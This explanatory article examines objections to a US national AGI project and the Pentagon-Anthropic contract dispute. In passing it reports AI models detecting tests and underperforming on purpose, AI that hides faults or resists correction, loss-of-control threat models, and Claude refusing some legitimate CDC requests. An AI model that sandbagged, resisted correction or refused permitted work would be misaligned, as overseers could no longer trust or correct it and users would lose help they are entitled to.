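# The fear that a national AGI project would militarize AI and provoke attack by rivals

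## Proposals for a national AGI project and the two objections to them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build it. Since 2024, several writers and officials have argued that the US government should take charge of the effort. Their usual model is the Manhattan Project, the secret US Army programme that produced the first atomic bombs in 1945.

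Some AI safety researchers oppose a national AGI project for two reasons. They fear that a security agency in charge of AGI would put weapons ahead of safety (the militarization objection). They also fear that other countries, especially China, would see the project as a bid for dominance and might sabotage or bomb it (the attack objection).

### Terms

Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many writers expect it soon after AGI, since an AI as good as human researchers could do AI research itself. In a national AGI project, a government directs and largely funds a programme to build AGI. Regulating AI companies or buying their products for the army doesn't count.

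In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) places a single project under direct government control at the far end of a range of possible government involvement. She takes no position on whether to have such a project, but points out that the US could come close to one without nationalizing any company. This is because, on a literal reading of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president put defence orders first, the government could claim so much computing power for one project that nobody else could train a leading model. It is disputed whether courts and Congress would allow this.

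A state has a decisive strategic advantage if it has lasting power to impose its will on all others. Advocates of a national AGI project tend to hope for something like this, and the objection that a project would provoke attack depends on rivals fearing such an advantage.

Scholars of war also distinguish preemptive attacks, which forestall an enemy attack that the attacker believes is imminent, from preventive attacks, which stop a rival from becoming stronger later when no attack by that rival appears imminent. A state that bombed a data centre because the AI being trained there might let its owner dominate the world in three years would be attacking preventively. Writers on AI often mistakenly call such an attack preemptive. The mistake matters because international lawyers are far more willing to excuse preemption than prevention, and nearly all of the attack objection concerns prevention.

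### The proposals

The idea of a national AGI project circulated in Silicon Valley for years before it reached Washington. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how such a project might work or fail, the idea entered the mainstream in June 2024, when the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays. In its chapter on government, *IV. The Project*, he predicted that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028.

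Aschenbrenner forecasts that AI will keep improving until leading scientists and officials agree that AGI is close. Something will then frighten officials in Washington, perhaps an AI that helps novices make bioweapons, or the discovery of Chinese spies in a leading laboratory. His precedents for this change of mood are Covid in March 2020 and the atomic bomb. Einstein wrote to the president about the bomb in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi got $6,000 after months of waiting, and the full effort began only in December 1941. Aschenbrenner thinks literal nationalization is possible but expects something smoother, such as a joint venture of AI laboratories, cloud companies and the government, on terms like those between the Pentagon and Boeing. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power.

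Aschenbrenner calls his main claim descriptive, but he also defends the project. He argues that no chief executive should hold power comparable to a nuclear arsenal, and that only the government's chain of command has a long record of keeping such power in check. He also thinks companies can't stop Chinese intelligence from stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, and anyone who copies the weights has the AI. Competing companies would race through the most dangerous period, whereas a unified effort with a clear lead could use part of that lead to solve safety problems. He wants the US to reach superintelligence before authoritarian states do and then enforce a nonproliferation regime on everyone else.

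The objectors could accept much of Aschenbrenner's argument. He wants the AGI project to be "integrally a defense project". He expects superintelligence to be, at least at first, the most powerful military weapon, and he lists protecting the data centres against sabotage "or outright attack" among the government's tasks. He isn't confident that the government would handle safety competently, but he argues that private laboratories would do worse. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the government or private laboratories would do better.

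*Against Aschenbrenner*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, instead criticizes the framing. It draws on securitization theory, which holds that an issue becomes a "security" matter partly because influential people present it as one. The post argues that Aschenbrenner's essays present AI this way, favour national security over the safety of humanity as a whole, neglect the option of a pause, and are too pessimistic about international collaboration. If the critique is right, talk of a Manhattan Project helps to bring one about. That is plausible, though budgets so far are much smaller than the talk would suggest.

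Five months after the essays came out, a US government advisory body backed the idea. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission reports to Congress on how economic ties with China affect national security, but has no money to fund projects itself. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), sent to Congress on 19 November, made 32 recommendations. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the top one was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, which the commissioners defined as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains. They asked for multiyear contracting authority, so that the government could make long commitments to AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted the Secretary of Defense to give the project a "DX rating", the highest priority for defence orders, which obliges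 suppliers to fill those orders first. The recommendation alarmed people in good part because it called for both a race and a role for the Pentagon.

In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, cites the phrase as one of many signs that nuclear comparisons now dominate the debate on AI policy. Wright was describing a competition, though, and did not announce an AGI programme.

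In November 2025 President Trump signed an order launching a national programme to use AI for science, though its name and rhetoric suggest something more ambitious. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" and describes a race for "global technology dominance". Its operative sections direct the Department of Energy to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers, federal scientific data, AI models for particular sciences, and laboratories where AI directs the experiments. The department must apply these to at least 20 challenges in fields such as fusion, critical materials and semiconductors. The order doesn't mention "AGI" or "superintelligence", and the work depends on funding from Congress.

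The spending fits that reading. The Department of Energy announced $320 million for Genesis in December 2025 and later named 26 challenges, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Unveils 26 S&T AI Challenges Under Genesis Mission*. In October 2026 it added 12 awards worth $159 million, bringing the first year's total to 297 projects. The recipients listed in the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) will simulate a fusion device, enlarge a database of RNA structures, design enzymes and run particle accelerators more efficiently, and none of them is building a general-purpose AI system.

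The title of the announcement, however, could mislead foreign analysts. Officials now apply the term "Super Intelligence" to almost any advanced AI they use in science. An analyst who read only the title and took it in the researchers' sense would conclude that Washington had a superintelligence programme, when the money was going to work on enzymes and geothermal wells.

### Where things stand at the end of 2026

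No publicly known US programme fits the definition of a national AGI project. The government directs the Genesis Mission, but the programme aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, not to build AGI (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The leading AI companies aim to build AGI, but they direct their own work, even after the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 and the creation of a Super Intelligence Force.

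Genesis is also small compared with the project Aschenbrenner had in mind. In FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs it, complained that it had too little money. About 15 federal agencies had committed a combined total of more than $5 billion, and industry partners another $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other support. Congress was not funding Genesis as if it thought it was in a race for the bomb. Both chambers had turned down a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft capped Genesis-related work across three of the department's offices at about $468 million.

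The classified work in Genesis deserves more suspicion. *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration, the branch of the Energy Department that looks after the US nuclear stockpile, is to work on classified AI development and advanced models. Outsiders can't tell how far that work goes, but nothing public suggests that its goal is AGI.

It is harder to judge whether China has a national AGI project. Aschenbrenner thought the Chinese government would probably launch a formidable AGI effort of its own. But Beijing's main AI initiative of 2025, "AI Plus", aimed to spread AI through industry and public services, and companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba were building the country's leading models. Neither is a single state project to build AGI, though China or the United States could have a secret one.

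Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, discussed the idea early in 2026 while defending a contract with the Pentagon. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*, quotes him as having long felt that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he added, "It doesn't seem super likely on current trajectory." He also said that AI companies acting as if they had more power than the government would terrify him, which is close to Aschenbrenner's point about the chain of command. Altman has an obvious interest in good relations with Washington and was speaking during a public row, so his remark is weak evidence of what he would do if officials made him an offer. His forecast has held up so far, and Aschenbrenner's has not failed either, since its window runs to 2028.

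### Tegmark's objection

The day after the Commission's report came out, the physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, publicly attacked it. "An AGI race is a suicide race," he wrote in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024). He argued that a system better than people at general problem-solving would also be better at AI research, so it could improve and copy itself at a terrifying rate. In his view, nobody knows how to control such a system or give it reliably human-friendly goals. A race would leave no time to find out and would give every competitor a reason to hand more decisions to the AI, so even the winner would lose control to its own AI.

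This argument is about loss of control, the failure of an AI system's developers to constrain what it does. It would apply equally to a company in San Francisco or a laboratory under the United Nations, because it doesn't depend on military involvement or an attack by rivals. Tegmark doesn't object to military AI as such. He includes defence among the uses of "Tool AI", the controllable AI he recommends building instead of AGI.

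Tegmark also presents the uncontrollability of AGI as something the leading experts agree on. Hastings-Woodhouse finds little scientific consensus on how hard the control problem is, and she quotes Anthropic's view that it could be anywhere from very easy to impossible. If control turned out to be easy, most of Tegmark's objection would no longer apply, but the other two objections would remain. The militarization objection is about a military having an obedient superintelligence, and a rival has more reason to fear domination by an AGI that works as intended than by one that doesn't.

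### The objections step by step

Holders of the militarization objection rarely spell it out. Reconstructed, it runs like this:

1. The government takes over the direction of AGI development because it regards AGI as a matter of national security.
2. A military or intelligence agency gains control, or at least enough of the money and secrets to set priorities.
3. The agency ranks weapons and speed above safety, so that tests, delays and research on control lose out when they conflict with either.
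4. Secrecy shuts out the people who might correct this, such as outside scientists, journalists and most of Congress.
5. The result is worse than competing companies would have produced: a system that escapes control, or dangerous weapons that nobody would otherwise have built.

Genesis shows that a government can invoke the Manhattan Project and still give the work to a civilian department, although this one also makes nuclear weapons. Control by a military agency therefore has to be argued for separately. Aschenbrenner disagrees with the objectors about how a government project compares with companies, because he expects commercial rivalry to damage safety more than a government would.

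The attack objection has more steps, because it depends on what a foreign government sees, believes and can do:

1. A rival learns that the project exists and roughly how far it has got.
2. The rival takes it for a bid for decisive strategic advantage, whatever its stated purpose.
3. The rival thinks that the bid could succeed, and it doesn't trust any promise about what the winner would do with its power. Political scientists call this a commitment problem: a state that is growing stronger can't bind itself not to use its future power.
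4. The rival prefers an attack to the alternatives, which include waiting, catching up, stealing the model and striking a bargain.
5. The rival has a means of attack that would set the project back, from cyber sabotage to a kinetic attack (one by physical force, such as a missile strike), and it accepts the risk of retaliation.
6. The rival would have left competing companies alone if they had been equally close to AGI.

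Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, come close to endorsing the whole argument, from militarization to attack by rivals. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI. They rate the risk of war as high under a US national project and as middling if companies continue under light regulation. They rate loss of control as high in both cases, and misuse by terrorists and other malicious actors as lower under the project. These ratings are their own judgements, without a model or data behind them. By these ratings, the extra danger of a national project comes from war and from a bad regime becoming permanent. Hastings-Woodhouse is neutral on the project itself but still wants its leaders to prepare for sabotage and military threats. She wants them to use any decisive advantage without violence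 and without taking away their adversaries' sovereignty, though she concedes that this may prove impossible. The 2025 thesis of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) goes further and relies on rivals' readiness to attack as a deterrent.

An argument that depends on many steps is less likely to hold than it seems. If, for illustration, each of the six steps had a four in five chance of holding once the earlier ones held, all six would hold about one time in four. A one in four chance of an attack on a nuclear power would still be an appalling risk, so the attack objection remains serious even with considerable doubt about its individual steps, unless one of them is close to impossible.

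## How a military sponsor could put weapons ahead of safety

An agency can neglect safety even if no one in it wants a dangerous AI. This happens when the people who need a weapon by a certain date also decide how much testing it gets, and anyone who notices a danger can't reach someone with the power to act.

### Goals, tests and the power to stop

A defence department would fund AGI to gain military superiority, and would judge progress by how useful the system is to commanders. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a superintelligence able to overwhelm other countries' armed forces would probably have to be an agent that pursues goals and acts on its own. Developers can't yet reliably give such an agent the goals they intend, so a military purpose could make the system harder to control even if the project skipped no tests. But companies build autonomous agents too,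 because customers pay for them. A clearer difference between a company and a military sponsor is that a company can refuse particular military uses, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon.

Somebody then has to test the system. Hastings-Woodhouse borrows a distinction from a 1983 report by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, between assessing a risk (estimating how large it is) and managing it (deciding whether to accept it). If the same people do both, their wish to go ahead can lead them to underestimate the risk. A programme manager with a delivery date wants to go ahead, whether the customer is the army or a software buyer. The Council nevertheless chose not to recommend separate staffs for the two tasks, because it worried that they would stop talking to each other.

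Somebody also needs the power to halt the work. Gibbons compares the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who decide whether to release their companies' models, with the president, who has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. By that comparison, a national project would replace one powerful individual with another. It would also make it riskier for subordinates to object publicly. An engineer who thinks her company is reckless can resign and talk to reporters, though she might be sued, whereas one who tells reporters about a classified programme risks prison.

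The first atomic test, Trinity, held in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, gives some idea of how a military sponsor weighs safety against its other aims. According to a US Department of Energy history, planners at first worried little about fallout and realized only as the test drew near that radioactive dust could endanger nearby towns. Two Los Alamos scientists, J. O. Hirschfelder and John Magee, warned in a memorandum that the towns might need to be evacuated. The National Security Archive, which has published documents on the episode, judges that safety was "not a top priority". General Leslie Groves, the army officer who ran the Manhattan Project, gave precautions some weight because he feared legal trouble, but he also wanted to keep the test secret.

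Groves behaved worse after the war. According to an article on Bunk about newly declassified documents, he misled Congress and the public about the effects of radiation, at first out of ignorance and later deliberately. The project scientists who had worked under him were best placed to correct the official account, but some of them, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, kept quiet.

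### How much risk a state will accept

Katzke and Futerman use a numerical example to show how fear of a rival changes the risk a government considers acceptable. In the example, the US is about to build superintelligence and believes it has a 90% chance of controlling the system and a 10% chance of losing control in a way that threatens human survival. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead. China would then either lose control of it or gain a decisive military advantage.

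A state that cares only about its own survival considers those two Chinese outcomes equally bad, because it either perishes with everyone else or exists at an enemy's mercy. Building therefore has a 10% chance of leading to the worst outcome and holding back has a 20% chance, so the state builds.

The decision depends heavily on treating defeat and extinction as equals. Katzke and Futerman don't divide their 20% between the two, but suppose that China would lose control as often as the US, one time in ten. Holding back then carries a 2% chance that China loses control and an 18% chance that China dominates. Somebody who cares only about human survival compares 10% with 2% and holds back. For anyone in between, let w be the badness of Chinese domination as a fraction of the badness of losing control. Building is the better bet only if

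0.10 < 0.02 + 0.18w

which requires w to be above about 0.44. An official who thinks foreign domination half as bad as the loss of humanity's future would go ahead, and a citizen who thinks it a third as bad would not.

This makes the militarization objection more precise. Defence ministries exist to prevent foreign domination, so their staff will tend to set w high, and can do so in good faith. An executive who feared only commercial defeat could never justify a 10% risk of extinction, because commercial defeat is trivial by comparison. But AI executives also claim that a less careful developer would take their place, which has the same structure as the argument about China. A military sponsor would therefore differ from such a company only in degree. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy, as it stood in 2025, let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious competitor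 was overtaking it.

The example also treats its two probabilities as fixed, but the decision can change both. An American project may frighten China into building faster, which raises the 20%. Racing pulls people and computers away from research on control, which raises the 10%. Katzke and Futerman add that superintelligence would give one state a decisive advantage only if AI improved very fast, since rivals could otherwise keep up. They also say that such fast improvement leaves the least time to adapt methods of control. Anyone who accepts the case for racing should therefore doubt a figure as low as 10%.

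By the same reasoning, if Washington could verify that China wasn't building superintelligence, and the 20% fell to 5%, even a perfectly selfish state would stop. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers that neither builds and races only because it expects the other to. A defence agency is poorly placed to rule out a Chinese project, though, because its intelligence staff have more reason to fear missing one than imagining one.

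### Compton's three in a million

A far stricter standard comes from the Manhattan Project. In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group at Berkeley whether an atomic explosion could fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air and release enough energy to spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Oppenheimer took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Chicago laboratory. In the usual story, which Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* retells, Compton decided the project should proceed only if the chance of catastrophe was below three in a million. A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times that limit.

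Compton probably never set that threshold. The number comes from an article that the novelist Pearl S. Buck published in *The American Weekly* in 1959, after talking to him. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces the passage, in which Buck gives the figure in her own words and adds that the calculated chance came out "slightly less". When the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley repeated the figure in 1975, Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, replied that nobody had ever found such a probability, because ignition was "simply impossible". Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* reports that Bethe thought Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. Horgan himself gives the number as one in three million, which is nine times smaller than Buck's.

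Another version gives no number. CounterPunch's *Trinity Bomb Test* (2025) quotes Compton, by way of Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, as insisting on "a firm and reliable conclusion" that the bombs could not explode the air or the sea. The article, an opinion piece, also says that General Groves forbade the test unless the scientists declared the risk to be zero. If that is right, Groves was as strict as any civilian about the risk of destroying the world, even if the project was casual about fallout.

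The physicists did find good reasons to think the atmosphere safe. In 1946, Teller and two colleagues wrote that even on generous assumptions, burning air would lose energy faster than the reaction could supply it. The nuclear history blog Restricted Data notes that their paper ends less confidently, with a "distant possibility" of some other kind of burning and a call for further work. Teller had also written in October 1945 that the risk was greater at the first test, because the conclusions then required more extrapolation from known facts. He may have exaggerated, since he was trying to reassure Enrico Fermi about the much larger hydrogen bomb. A 1979 study ruled out ignition altogether. Igniting the oceans would take twenty times as much deuterium as they contain and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

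Compton was the official who had treated the question as a matter of life and death for the planet. Yet Bethe told Horgan in 1991 that Compton never saw Bethe's calculations, or the better ones that followed, and that the idea went on haunting him.

AGI developers can't repeat what the physicists did, even if they adopt Compton's attitude. The physicists had well-tested laws about how nuclei repel one another. Compton and Oppenheimer, who feared a German bomb, could also keep the work going during the calculations because no bomb would exist for another three years. AGI developers have no comparable laws for predicting what goals a neural network will acquire in training, and the danger may arise during the training itself.

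Civilian regulation offers a sounder benchmark. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses US power plants, requires designers to show that a large core meltdown would occur less than once in 10,000 years, as Hastings-Woodhouse notes. A 10% gamble is a thousand times the yearly chance that this rule allows, and a meltdown wouldn't endanger humanity. But neither calculation nor regulation settles how much risk is too much. The Hastings Center makes this point about Trinity and the first nuclear reactor. The scientists in charge made a value judgement when they decided that their evidence was strong enough to justify the risk of an error. They made it for everyone else, most of whom didn't know there was anything to decide.

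### Who is cleared to know

A security clearance lets a vetted person see secrets up to a certain level. Officials also divide secret work into compartments and give people access only to the ones their jobs require. This limits what any one spy can steal, but an engineer who sees a strange result may not know that a colleague in another compartment has seen the same thing. Outside researchers can't run their own tests on the system, repeat the insiders' experiments or publish an objection.

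Compartmentalization can keep information from very senior people. According to Restricted Data, Franklin Roosevelt never told Harry Truman, his last vice-president, about the atomic bomb. Truman had to decide on its use within months of becoming president.

Restricting information can also delay the project that the restriction is meant to protect. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) describes how British scientists sent their American colleagues the MAUD report, which was well ahead of American theory. Lyman Briggs, who then headed the US programme, filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist on the British side, eventually flew over to find out why nobody had replied, and told the physicist Ernest Lawrence about the findings directly. The two then lobbied Washington for the full-scale effort that followed. Briggs may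 simply have been a poor manager, but a system that passes information through one official depends on that official's competence.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues against secrecy in AI in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He expects a company that reaches AGI to keep it secret for months, for fear of public backlash and of spurring on competitors, with the White House's knowledge and help. On the AI Futures Project blog, he predicts that only a few dozen people would then be responsible for checking whether the system was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which worries to dismiss. They would hesitate to consult outside experts, because each one could leak the secret.

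Small numbers matter because of a distinction Kokotajlo draws between two kinds of failure. Most faults in an AI system don't stop people from finding and fixing them, but a few would lead the system to hide the fault or resist correction. If the system is more capable than its overseers, one such fault could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Kokotajlo thinks a secret project would most likely produce an AI that is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its developers intended, while the people in charge believe it is safe. He gives rough probabilities for this in a footnote, but they refer to numbered types that don't match the list he has just given, so they add little to the argument.

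He wants the public to know what the newest systems can do, but he doesn't want companies to give away the model weights. He suggests giving at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to any model that a company still uses internally. Companies would also publish a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a given use, and let their employees criticize it in public. He estimates that 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower would go into checking the system.

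Kokotajlo used to oppose such openness because he thought it would speed up the race. He changed his mind after concluding that rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that China's government will learn of an American AGI whether or not the American public does. He cites the Manhattan Project, which Stalin knew more about than Congress did. This is a good precedent, but it doesn't prove that foreign spies will always succeed. If they failed, publishing the system's abilities would give China new information. Secrecy also carries a risk, since what rivals can't see may alarm them.

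His argument applies as much to a company that shares its secrets with the White House as to an army laboratory. A national project would strengthen the forces he describes, because criminal law enforces classification but not a company's confidentiality agreement. Aschenbrenner wants strict secrecy to keep the weights from China, and their views are compatible on that point. They disagree about the safety case and the list of capabilities, which, unlike the weights, a thief couldn't run on a computer.

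### The scientists who objected

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, joined the project because he feared that Germany would build the bomb first. He left after learning late in 1944 that the Germans had no serious bomb programme, but hardly anyone followed him. Germany had largely given up on a bomb by 1942, as Inside Science notes, so the threat that drew many scientists into the project had faded before most of the work began.

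Germany surrendered in May 1945. In terms of Katzke and Futerman's example, the 20% had turned out to be close to zero, but work on the bomb continued at full speed for other reasons. The United States was still at war with Japan, and officials wanted Truman to know whether the bomb worked before he negotiated with Stalin in July. This is the most troubling part of the history for anyone who hopes, as Aschenbrenner does, that a national AGI project will slow down once it is clearly ahead.

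In June 1945 a committee of Chicago scientists under James Franck urged the government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. The Franck Report proposed a demonstration in an uninhabited place and predicted a nuclear arms race if the US struck first. In July Leo Szilard, who had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, gathered about 70 signatures for a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had rejected published terms of surrender. The petition went through official channels and didn't reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima.

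The government did have a formal way to hear from scientists. A panel of four physicists advised the Interim Committee, a civilian-led body that advised the president on atomic matters. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, the physicists weren't full members of the committee, their advice wasn't binding, and officials set up the panel partly to appease scientists who worried about using the bomb and about an arms race with the Soviet Union. The panel supported using the bomb on Japan, which many of the physicists' colleagues opposed.

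None of this is evidence that the army built an unsafe bomb. The dissenters objected to how the government would use a weapon that worked, whereas the militarization objection is largely about a system that may not do what its makers intend. No company built an atomic bomb, so nobody can say whether commercial owners would have listened better. Ord draws hints from the history but warns against using it as a detailed guide. In 2022 he listed several differences: the world wasn't on the brink of total war, AI wasn't a weapon, and companies might do more of the work than governments. The last difference still holds, but the second would be weaker for a project funded by a defence department.

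### Careful states and the measures a project could adopt

The US Navy is the best example of a military handling dangerous technology safely. It has run nuclear reactors at sea since the submarine *Nautilus* first sailed under nuclear power in 1955, and by its own account it has never had a reactor accident. It lost two nuclear submarines, *Thresher* in 1963 and *Scorpion* in 1968, but investigators blamed neither loss on a nuclear accident. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who created the programme, ran it for more than three decades, and his office was responsible for each reactor from design to disposal. His successors serve eight-year terms, so they may still be in charge when any shortcuts they take cause problems.

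The navy did this during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so a military can stay cautious even when it fears a rival. But the navy had advantages that an AGI project would lack. Its engineers understood the physics of a reactor and could test a prototype on land. Its crews also live close to the reactor, which gives the navy a direct interest in safety. Hastings-Woodhouse cites evidence that AI models can tell when they are being tested and may underperform on purpose, which a reactor can't do.

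Hastings-Woodhouse's proposals borrow from such institutions, and they would do most to restore testing and the power to stop development. An audit team would look for weaknesses in the project's safety methods. A separate team would only estimate the chance of catastrophe, and others would decide whether to accept it. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by contacting one designated person, though a longer halt would need approval from higher up. Before each main stage of a model's development, and before the model received wider powers, the technical teams would have to present a safety case to a civilian-led board of experts, which could approve it only by a supermajority. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a single project has an advantage over competing companies here, because it could adopt one set of limits without fear that the least careful domestic competitor would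 gain by ignoring them.

Congress would have to give the board its powers, and the precedents are discouraging. Congress gave binding authority to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission but much less to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees nuclear weapons plants and is closer to what an AGI project would need. The Energy Department must let that board in and answer its recommendations, but may reject them. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that there is also a technical difficulty, since nobody can yet write a full safety case for a model much more advanced than today's. A project that kept her rules would therefore probably have to pause, and its sponsor would probably ask for an exception.

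Her measures only partly make up for the project's secrecy. An employee could raise a safety concern anonymously through a representative, and a three-person panel would have to resolve it. That would have helped Szilard more than his petition did. The board could also recruit from independent groups such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. But these experts would need clearances and would have to work inside the project, and there would be far fewer of them than the ten thousand outsiders Kokotajlo wants.

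The sponsor would still decide the project's goal. Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board to technical safety, to avoid giving it too much power, and leaves strategic uses of AI to others in government. She admits that the line between technical safety and strategy is blurred, and that worry about competitors could affect how much risk the board tolerates without its members noticing. She expects that if tests were inconclusive, the project would be tempted to accept some chance of catastrophe for fear of falling behind.

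So even a well-designed project, with honest testers and a properly informed board, could still take the 10% gamble. Hastings-Woodhouse would let the board set its own limits on acceptable risk, but board members who receive the same briefings on China as the generals may well come to share the generals' view of China. Congress could instead set a maximum risk in law that stays the same whatever China does, just as the limit on core meltdowns doesn't rise when another country builds reactors faster. Such a law would be only as reliable as the project's risk estimates, and Congress could repeal it in a panic, but repeal would at least require a vote.

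## What the US military's dealings with AI companies show

Since 2024 the US military has used models from companies that are trying to build AGI. In 2026 the Pentagon fell out with one of them, Anthropic, over who decides how the military may use a model. This dispute is the best recent evidence on whether state involvement makes military use of frontier AI more likely, partly because it went to court and exposed negotiations that would normally have stayed private.

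### From contract to ultimatum

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received awards with the same ceiling. Anthropic was a willing supplier. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and that the company had a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Its terms for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could neither see nor block what the military asked Claude to do.

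In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon AI platform GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended them largely on technical grounds by email to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

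Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his department on 9 January 2026 to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts, so Anthropic's competitors faced the same demand. When he met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally keeps for companies with ties to foreign adversaries, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act.

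Presidents have mostly used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to speed up defence orders or expand production of scarce goods. Hegseth proposed to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without its restrictions. It is doubtful that the act allows this. Making a factory deliver its usual product sooner is different from making a company change its terms of sale, and forcing it to retrain a model would go further. Hegseth never carried out the threat, so no court has ruled on it. If he had succeeded, the defence department would have decided how the military could use a leading AI model while the company that built it remained privately owned.

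Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies that depended on them six months to do so. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and he signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The court found this message hard to reconcile with Michael's claim two days before it that Anthropic was an unacceptable threat to national security.

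### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon's argument is partly about democracy. Voters can remove the president, and Congress can question his generals, but neither can do much about a software company that adds its own prohibitions to those in the law. In a 2 March memorandum, Michael objected to terms that would bind the military more tightly than the law does. He later told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to its prohibitions. If they did say this, he was right to find it unworkable in a battle. Altman has a similar worry about companies that act as if they had more power than the government.

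Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports a CNBC interview on 20 November in which Michael also argued that weapons developers, who make up much of the Pentagon's supply chain, have little use for a model they can't use for weapons. He said that Anthropic forbade both battlefield management and weapons development. This goes well beyond the two prohibitions in the court's account, so he may have been describing other terms or overstating the ban.

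His evidence that Claude might fail the military is weaker. Claude had refused some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but they were using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Michael said an Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object. Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that the government later abandoned the claim that the company could do this to a model it had already delivered.

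The Pentagon also denied wanting to do either of the things that Anthropic prohibited. According to the radio station WFMD, its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in developing autonomous weapons that work without human involvement. If that was true, Anthropic's terms would have restricted the military little at the time. The Pentagon still had a reason to resist them that would alarm people who fear militarization. It may want such weapons once AI is reliable enough, and it didn't want to need a supplier's permission.

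### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures later that month and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for publicly criticizing it.

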